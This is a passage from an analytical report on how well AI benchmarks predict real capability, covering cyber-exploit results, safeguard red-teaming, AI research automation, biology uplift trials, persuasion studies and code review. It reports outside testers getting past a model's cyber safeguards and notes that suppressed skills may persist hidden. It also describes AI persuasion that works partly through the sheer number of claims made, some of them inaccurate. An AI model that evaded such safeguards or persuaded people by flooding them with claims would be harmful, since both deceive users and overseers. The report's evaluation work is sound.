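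The missing comparison is with an Opus 4.7 trained the same way but without the effort to reduce cyber skill. If that model would have scored 80%, the effort removed seven points while coding continued to improve, which would be good evidence that the two skills are separable. If it would also have scored 73%, the effort had no effect, and the coding gains were of a kind that doesn't help on CyberGym. That would also suggest some separability, but not as a result of Anthropic's effort.

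A flat score is hard to interpret because scores on individual tests can stall or fall between versions for many reasons. In Anthropic's launch figures, the score on BrowseComp, which tests web search, fell from 83.7% to 79.3% with Opus 4.7. That was a larger drop than on CyberGym, and Anthropic reported no attempt to make the model worse at searching.

Any reduction also seems to have been incomplete. Cheng and colleagues tested Claude models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold funds on a blockchain. Attackers had robbed all 12, but the reports appeared after the models' training data ended. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview exploited a contract called Truebit, which none of the older Claude models in the comparison could do. One contract is a tiny sample, but the result is evidence against the idea that Anthropic had kept Opus 4.7's attack skills at their earlier level.

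Opus 4.7 is therefore weak evidence that developers can hold back a frontier model's cyber skill while improving its coding, though it is better evidence that a coding gain needn't raise the score on a particular cyber test. The experiments that filtered hazardous biology out of the training data are more convincing because the researchers trained matched models with and without that material.

### Claude Opus 5: no deliberate cyber training

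Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, reports that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks and that its cyber skill probably comes from general improvement. The claim about training covers only practice at cyber tasks. The model had almost certainly read about security, since its training data included public web pages and text generated by other models.

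The next table gives results for three models with their safeguards off.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets under full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
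| CyScenarioBench, multi-stage attacks | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 improved greatly on Opus 4.8. It nearly matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at finding flaws that cause crashes, but it remained well behind at turning them into exploits. Among attempts in the Firefox test that gained at least partial control, about 13% of Opus 4.8's produced working exploits, compared with about 60% of Opus 5's and about 98% of Mythos 5's.

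Anthropic says the Firefox results show that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. But the test supplies crashes that Opus 4.6 had already discovered, so even partial success measures an early stage of exploitation rather than discovery. OSS-Fuzz supports the claim better because the model has to find the flaw itself. However, sources disagree on Opus 4.8's OSS-Fuzz score. Epoch AI, citing Anthropic's Mythos 5 system card, gives a crash rate of 61.5%, while the Opus 5 card gives 38.5%. The two numbers add up to 100%, so one of them may be the failure rate. If 61.5% is correct, Opus 5 improved much less at discovery than the table suggests, but its gain in exploitation is unchanged.

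AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three ranges and found it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview overall. It completed one range, The Last Ones, in eight of ten attempts, compared with six for a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview and three for GPT-5.5. Eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%, so these results don't establish that Opus 5 is better than Mythos Preview on this range.

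Opus 5 did not finish the other two ranges. "Doing Life" resembles The Last Ones but adds basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model has finished it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one more than any earlier model, but on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. In Cooling Tower, it captured three of five flags in its best attempts. The later Mythos Preview checkpoint is the only model to have finished that range, in three of ten attempts.

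The ranges test different skills from exploit development, which is why Opus 5 can do well on them despite being weaker at developing exploits. AISI builds the ranges around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A model has to explore a network, keep track of what it has learned and connect many steps, which is closer to the long office and programming tasks where Opus 5 improved most. It doesn't have to build a new exploit against a hardened browser. The ranges also have no active defenders, and AISI gives the model a foothold in the network at the start. AISI judges that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them.

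Mythos 5's lead in exploitation may come from security training that Opus 5 lacked, which would suggest that exploitation skill can be separated from coding skill. It may also come from a larger model or more training of every kind. A model's level of skill is hard to infer from the absence of targeted training. Anthropic described Sonnet 5's cyber skill in almost the same words as Opus 5's, but Sonnet 5 produced no full exploits on ExploitBench and completed 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges. The gap between the Mythos and Opus models persisted in September, when Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the company's cyber tests.

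### Refusal and inability

All these comparisons depend on switching the safeguards off. In normal use, a probe checks Opus 5's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic hired outside testers to try to get past these safeguards on tasks involving harmful cyber activity. Trajectory Labs completed one task in about 100 hours, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours, and Gray Swan's automated attacker failed at every task after 150 attempts at each.

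Yet with the safeguards off, the same model had produced 131 working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts. The filter also lets anyone use the model to search for flaws in source code but blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers do more often. A tester with ordinary access would therefore find the model good at one kind of search and bad at the other, even if it were equally skilled at both.

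Safeguards could make a more capable model score lower than a less capable one. Opus 5 is much more capable than Opus 4.8, but its filters catch a much larger share of harmful cyber activity. A tester with ordinary access could therefore see Opus 5 do worse than Opus 4.8 on exploit tasks.

The same problem is harder with Opus 4.7 because Anthropic intervened during training. As with unlearning, the model may have kept much of the suppressed knowledge, and switching off an external filter wouldn't reveal it. Researchers could check by briefly retraining the model on security tasks. If its scores rose much faster than those of a model that had never had the skill, the intervention had mostly suppressed the skill instead of removing it.

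### How well coding scores would have forecast the results

These gains are easier to compare as odds, the number of successes for each failure, than as percentages. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the odds of success rose about threefold on SWE-bench Pro (from 1.15 to 3.50), 1.7-fold on CyberGym, and 12-fold on ExploitGym. ExploitGym's developers estimate that only about 65% of its flaws allow the required kind of attack, and counting only those raises the increase to 14-fold.

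A single underlying ability could still explain all three. In the ECI's formula, a gain in capability of $\Delta C$ multiplies the odds on benchmark $b$ by

$$e^{\alpha_b \Delta C}$$

so a benchmark with a steeper slope $\alpha_b$ shows a larger jump. ExploitGym's slope would have to be about 2.3 times SWE-bench Pro's, and CyberGym's about half of it. Someone who had known these slopes in March could have forecast Mythos Preview's exploit skill from its coding score. But ExploitGym didn't exist yet, and nobody can estimate a slope reliably when all the earlier models score close to zero. The coding score would have justified expecting better cyber performance, but not a twelvefold rise in the odds of a working exploit.

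With Opus 4.7, a forecaster would have erred in the other direction. Its coding gains suggested a higher CyberGym score, but the score didn't rise. Anthropic had announced that it was trying to reduce cyber skill, so a careful forecaster would have distrusted the usual relationship between coding and cyber skill. Without such an announcement, nobody outside the company would have had a reason to distrust that relationship.

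Anthropic reports that Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many general evaluations and has comparable ability to do AI research. A forecast of similar cyber skill based on those results would have been right about causing crashes and attacking weakly defended networks, but wrong about developing exploits. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5's odds of producing a working exploit were about seven times Opus 5's. If the two models are equally good at coding, a forecast based only on coding scores can't explain that difference, whatever slope it uses, so exploit development must depend on something that coding tests don't measure.

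Partial success at exploitation would have been a more useful warning than a coding score. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 gained at least partial control in 68.8% of attempts but finished an exploit in only 8.8%. A model that often gets partway only needs to become more reliable at the remaining steps. Two months later, Opus 5 finished an exploit in 52.4% of attempts.

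## Coding, mathematics and the ability to do AI research

Coding is also the usual proxy for a model's ability to do AI research. Companies track that ability, and some tie safety thresholds to it, because a model that could do most of the research behind its successor might greatly speed up AI development. How well coding scores predict research ability depends on what other skills research requires.

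### The parts of a research project

Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a 2024 study of eight researchers, found that they form hypotheses quickly and take much longer to implement them, but that both steps are crucial. A model could therefore do the tasks that take up most of a researcher's time and still be unable to do the research alone.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is modeled on O\*NET, a US database that breaks jobs into tasks. It lists over 60 tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The first five cover choosing questions, designing experiments, engineering, and judging results.

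Most research benchmarks test the engineering part of research. The descriptions below come mainly from a survey of such benchmarks in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The last column is an interpretation of those descriptions.

| Test | Task | Skill it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a published study from its code and data | Engineering |
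| PaperBench | Replicate AI research | Engineering |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine-learning contests | Engineering |
| RE-Bench | Solve seven research-engineering problems under time limits | Engineering, some design |
| PostTrainBench | Give small models further training to raise their test scores | Engineering, some design |
| MLS-Bench | Devise and build a better method for an existing system | Design and engineering |
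| MLR-Bench | Take a workshop topic from idea to manuscript | All four, as graded by a language model |

In every row but the last, the benchmark's designers have chosen the question and decided what counts as success. A high correlation between SWE-bench and RE-Bench across models would therefore mainly show that two engineering tests give similar results. METR's time horizon, which the ECI predicts fairly well, has a similar limit. Epoch AI illustrates this by contrasting fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects at once in a million-line codebase, without a clear criterion for success.

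Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. One of three manuscripts from a system called AI Scientist-v2 passed the acceptance threshold for a workshop in 2025. But acceptance depends partly on luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of at least one success, and can leave the rejections unreported.

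### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tried another method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They take the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet and give it to an AI agent, a model that uses tools over many steps. The paper's authors then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

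They took one research question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The first was whether a language model's personality can be broken into traits and controlled by changing the model's parameters. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data, but not when the data have changed harmlessly. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, processors for experiments, and full access to the web.

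The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. People stepped in to handle logistics, such as a bug in the agent software, and later to extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents did better than the team's collaborators had expected, since nine of the eleven surveyed before the experiments had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors. Yet the original authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

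Both graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, then gave up on them too soon. One had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but stopped after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind could exist. Its grader objected that a few failed attempts couldn't support such a claim.

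Each agent could send its draft to a reviewing agent that saw only the paper. These reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, so models may be better at recognizing weak research than at fixing it. But Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that, since both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

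They repeated the tabular-data task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, but the new agent improved on the earlier one by finding a dataset with real changes in it. It also spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days, whereas the Claude agents had left more than half of theirs unspent.

Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approaches. A more serious problem is that the study had no human control, since a skilled researcher might also write a weak paper in six days. The team replies that the main objections were to the choice of experiments, not their number, and that the agents didn't use the resources they had. A shortage of time therefore probably doesn't explain the agents' failure, but the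 study still doesn't show how a person would have done.

The core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and it discloses this as a possible bias. It also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest models, partly because Anthropic had limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Still, a similar agent running the older Opus 4.6 had built and released an iPhone app for the same team, so success at a long engineering project evidently doesn't guarantee success at an open research question.

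### Research with a score to improve

Agents have done far better at research when they had a number to raise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The floor is the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling is the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The score is the share of the distance between them that a method recovers:

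$$\frac{\text{result}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

Two researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, while Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, so models of this generation can design successful experiments under some conditions. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

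An agent that gets a score after each experiment can tell whether it is getting closer. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to judge that themselves, with only written reviews to help. This probably explains much of the difference in outcome, although the tasks and the agent software also differed. If so, scores on research benchmarks will overstate how well a model does on questions where nobody has defined success in advance.

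Anthropic's training-code test gives the model the same advantage. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't translate into faster training of real models. The test is more useful for comparing one Claude model with the next.

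### What developers measure inside their companies

Developers can also see how well models do in the developers' in-house research, which no public benchmark measures. They report large gains, but each developer defines and judges success differently.

| Measure | Reported result | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research "led" by Claude | Under 1% to 26%, February to August 2026 | Claude completes most of a task and a person supervises |
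| Claude's success on the most open-ended coding sessions | 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026 | Another Claude model judges that the task clearly succeeded without corrections |
| Claude's next research step better than the researcher's | 51% to 64%, November 2025 to April 2026 | Another Claude model judges, knowing how the session ended |
| OpenAI's "research intern" | Goal reached by September 2026 | A system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction |

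Even the word "open-ended" changes meaning. In the second row, it covers problems with no clear specification, such as finding out why thousands of training jobs have crashed. That is hard, but the engineer can check whether the crashes have stopped. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no comparable signal that they had answered the question.

The first row comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at level 4 it "leads". By August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but no measured area was at level 5. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter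 of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March instead of under 1% in February.

The share of tasks above a cut-off can rise steeply even when the underlying change is moderate. Suppose that levels of automation across tasks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level. An average of 3.68 would put 26% of tasks at 4 or above and 91% at 3 or above, which fits both August figures. With the same spread, an average of 2.8 would put just under 1% at 4 or above. On these assumptions, the average would need to rise by only about 0.9 of a level to take the share from under 1% to 26%. That would still be fast for six months, but less dramatic than "26 times as much" suggests.

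Of these measures, the one in the third row comes closest to testing research judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

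Neither group represents ordinary research. If a fraction $q$ of all decisions resembled the detours and the rest resembled the strong choices, Claude would do better in a share of

$$0.64q+0.20(1-q)$$

This reaches one half only when $q$ is about 0.68, so Mythos Preview would match the researchers overall only if they took a wrong turn at about two in three decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that judgement is improving, but it is only about 17 of the 129 moments.

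### Real tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company's research intern can handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reports that agents' success rates on researchers' requests generally rose from January to July 2026 for tasks of several lengths. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

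Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), takes a less favourable view of OpenAI's progress. He reads an OpenAI chart as showing that the length of real research tasks agents complete without help stayed near 15 minutes from January to July, while scores on public tests rose. For comparison, METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. The models and the conditions for success differ, so their ratio means little, but a long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't ensure a long one in a company's daily work.

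Agents' overall success rate can rise while the share of tasks they complete without help stays flat. In a hypothetical example, agents succeed at 50% of long tasks in January, but 40% of those successes need help, so they complete 30% of the tasks alone. By July they succeed at 65%, but 54% of those successes need help, so they still complete only about 30% of the tasks alone.

Models could also improve while the line stays flat. OpenAI says that its researchers now give agents more complex work, so a July task may be harder than a January task that takes a person equally long. Benchmarks with fixed tasks avoid this problem, but they don't reflect changes in the work researchers need done. OpenAI could test for improvement by giving the January and July models the same sample of real requests and counting how many each completes without help.

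### How much judgement AI progress needs

Weak research judgement would matter less if AI progress depended mostly on engineering. Jack Clark of Anthropic argues for something close to this in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He writes that many of AI researchers' tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person a few hours and are now within models' time horizons. Anthropic adds that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

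The usual way to estimate the effect is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If engineering takes 70% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project runs 2.7 times as fast. If AI makes the engineering a hundred times faster, the project still runs only 3.3 times as fast. Better engineering therefore helps even when people make all the decisions, but its effect levels off. Anthropic has found that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

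This arithmetic assumes that people keep doing the remaining 30% equally well. They may not if agents produce more results than anyone can check. It also leaves out computing power, which OpenAI expects may become a more important constraint. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of frontier development depends on open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge when interpreting their findings.

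Outsiders have had trouble checking the companies' claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with automated research. It concluded that a staff survey cited there gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also criticized the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

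METR later had much more access, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal information. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's main finding was that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Both conclusions can be true under Amdahl's law. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge between them.

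### Mathematics with and without known answers

Mathematics offers another comparison between solving set problems and doing research. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier. When Epoch AI gave it a fixed budget and 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved, it solved two.

Despite the large gap, a single ability could still explain both results, as with Mythos Preview's coding and cyber scores. The open problems would have to be about 7.2 logits harder than the set problems. But the gap shows that a nearly perfect score on the hardest set problems is little help in predicting how many open problems a model will solve.

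Two solutions also shouldn't count as a poor result by human standards. Such a list consists of problems that mathematicians have failed to solve, so the human score on it starts at zero. The set problems, by contrast, had to have answers that the people setting them already knew.

In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check is strong evidence that a proof is correct, if the formal statement matches the intended problem, but it doesn't show that the result is new or important. OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

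The manuscripts show that AI could do more in mathematics than it did in the fixed-budget run, but they don't give a success rate to compare with two in 68. To make that comparison, outsiders would need to know how many problems OpenAI's model attempted, how much computing it used on each, and how people chose the problems. AI research has no equivalent of Lean. A program can check that an experiment ran and that its code produces the reported numbers, but someone still has to decide whether the experiment answers the question.

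## Trials with people: from test scores to practical help and persuasion

Many of the outcomes that worry governments depend both on a model and on how a person responds to its advice or arguments. A model's score on a biology test measures only its answers, but a novice using the model also has to ask good questions, notice wrong answers, and carry out the instructions by hand.

The score also doesn't measure what the person could have done without the model. A randomized trial measures this by assigning people at random to work with or without the model. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model. Researchers call this difference uplift.

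Suppose 20 of 100 novices succeed at a laboratory task using only a search engine. Another 20 fail because they don't know what to do, and the remaining 60 fail because they can't do it reliably. A model that answers every question perfectly could raise successes to at most 40.

### Novices in a laboratory

By mid-2025, models did very well on written biology tests. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to help with practical virology problems. The leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it, even in their own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

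Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much mid-2025 models help novices in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who was in which group.

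The five tasks used non-hazardous materials to represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome measure was whether participants succeeded at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

The table gives the share of each group that succeeded. Except for cell culture and the core sequence, the percentages are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

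| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

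Only five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed the core sequence. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the 6.6% rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

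After seeing these results, the team fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, so that the more frequent successes on easier tasks could inform the estimates for harder ones. The team estimated an uplift of 1.42 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the AI models helped at all. An analysis chosen after the results are known is weaker evidence than a planned one, but this one makes a very large effect on novices of this kind unlikely and leaves a modest effect quite possible.

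The model group also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In cell culture, the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average. When almost nobody finishes a task, these early steps may be a better warning than the final success rate, as with Opus 4.8's half-finished exploits.

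### The same generation of models on written tests

Zhang and colleagues gave novices much the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but tested them only on computer-based tasks. Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas novices could spend hours on some tasks.

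The laboratory trial would have detected an effect of that size. Multiplying the internet group's odds by 4.16 would have raised completion of the core sequence from 6.6% to about 23%, or 3.4 times as many people, which is outside the trial's interval. The comparison is rough because the participants and tasks differed, and Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned only some people. But the two studies used models of the same generation, so weaker models probably don't explain the difference in results.

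Some of the loss occurs before laboratory work begins. On a test of molecular biology, Zhang and colleagues found that a model alone scored 49.2% and novices using models scored 25.3%, so the novices had better answers available than the ones they submitted. Something similar may have happened in the laboratory, where people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model.

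The rest of the loss probably has several causes. Both laboratory groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. In DNA assembly, the one task where the model group did slightly worse, the models often gave the wrong sequences and supplies. The model group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no better at requesting the right ones.

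People working with a model can score higher than the model does alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. The novices could search the web, and a few found the questions online, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a model's own score is an upper limit on what people can achieve with it, so a low score may not be enough to rule out a danger.

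No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public, and the 2025 result is a poor guide to them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Better models might remove the mistakes in DNA sequences, and laboratory automation might reduce the need for hands-on skill. We can't tell from higher scores on written tests how much either change would raise the completion rate.

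### Whether persuasion follows general capability

Persuasion needs no skilled user, because the model talks to its target directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group.

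The study compares persuasion with the computation used in pretraining, a rough proxy for general capability, rather than with benchmark scores. Across all models, persuasion was 1.59 points higher for each tenfold increase in computation. When the researchers gave open models identical further training, so that they differed in little but scale, the gain was 1.83 points.

Among models that companies had finished in their own ways, the gain was only 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85). Scale may still have had a real effect, but other differences between the models clearly mattered more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, which the researchers took to be the same size. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to get that gain from scale.

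The instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Models told to argue with facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added just 0.43 points.

The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4o to predict which reply would persuade best, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The small model needed GPT-4o's selections to reach this result, but anyone judging by its size or general scores would still have badly underestimated how persuasive it could be.

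Persuasiveness seems to rise with general capability when everything else is equal. But developers can also raise it separately, so a general capability index would be a weak proxy for persuasiveness among finished models.

### AI against expert persuaders

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared frontier models with people who had a record of persuading others. It collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion on ten British policy issues, compared with a non-political chat.

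| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top 10% or so of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement of about a point could be due to chance.

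The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That figure rests on only 13 averages, and the groups differed in other ways too, but the experiment with the limits also suggests that making more claims helps to persuade people.

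Benchmarks rarely score speed or volume, so they would not have shown the source of the AI's lead. The number of accurate claims also predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims, and in the 2025 study, telling the March version of GPT-4o to use information lowered the accurate share of its claims from 78% to 62%. But volume doesn't fully explain the AI's persuasiveness, because it still matched coached debaters when it wrote at their pace.

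The AI's advantage also held when people were deciding whether to donate real money. Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

But most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid, and people may be less willing to spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a chatbot in ordinary life.

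### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified counts a programming problem as solved if the repaired code passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the change and decides whether to accept it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

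Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Models did 35 percentage points worse with maintainers than with the automated tests before this adjustment, and 24 points worse after it.

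The baseline comes from only 47 human changes, so its true value could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Based on the two reported gaps, a baseline in that range would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 29 points. The gap is therefore real, but its size is less certain than the published figure implies.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but the tests didn't detect this. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did worse on code quality than the Claude models, so two models with similar test scores can differ in how much of their work a project would use.

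The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write the tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked, but that sample is small.

METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't do acceptable work. The models had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after comments, and better instructions might fix many of the faults. The study also didn't measure whether the models help programmers. An earlier METR test of that found that early-2025 AI slowed experienced open-source developers down, at a time when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

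### Why no single correction works

In all three areas, the outcome depended on something the usual tests leave out: practical skill in the laboratory, the speed and volume of argument in persuasion, and a project's standards in coding. But the person has a different role in each. The novice has to use the model well, the voter only has to read what it writes, and the maintainer judges finished work. Training the user might therefore help the novice but would make no difference with the voter.

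Biology and coding scores overstated how much the models would help people, while the small model could become more persuasive than its size suggested. A developer therefore can't correct these errors by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, and a correction measured on one generation of models may not work for the next.

Trials can measure the gap directly, but they are slow. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while Hong and colleagues' participants were still in the laboratory, and the results came out six months after the last session.

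## Using one evaluation as a proxy in safety decisions

Trials with people take months, so developers base most release decisions on tests they can finish in hours or days. They may use a low score on these proxies to rule out a danger without measuring the dangerous capability itself, or treat a high score as a warning that the capability should now be measured.

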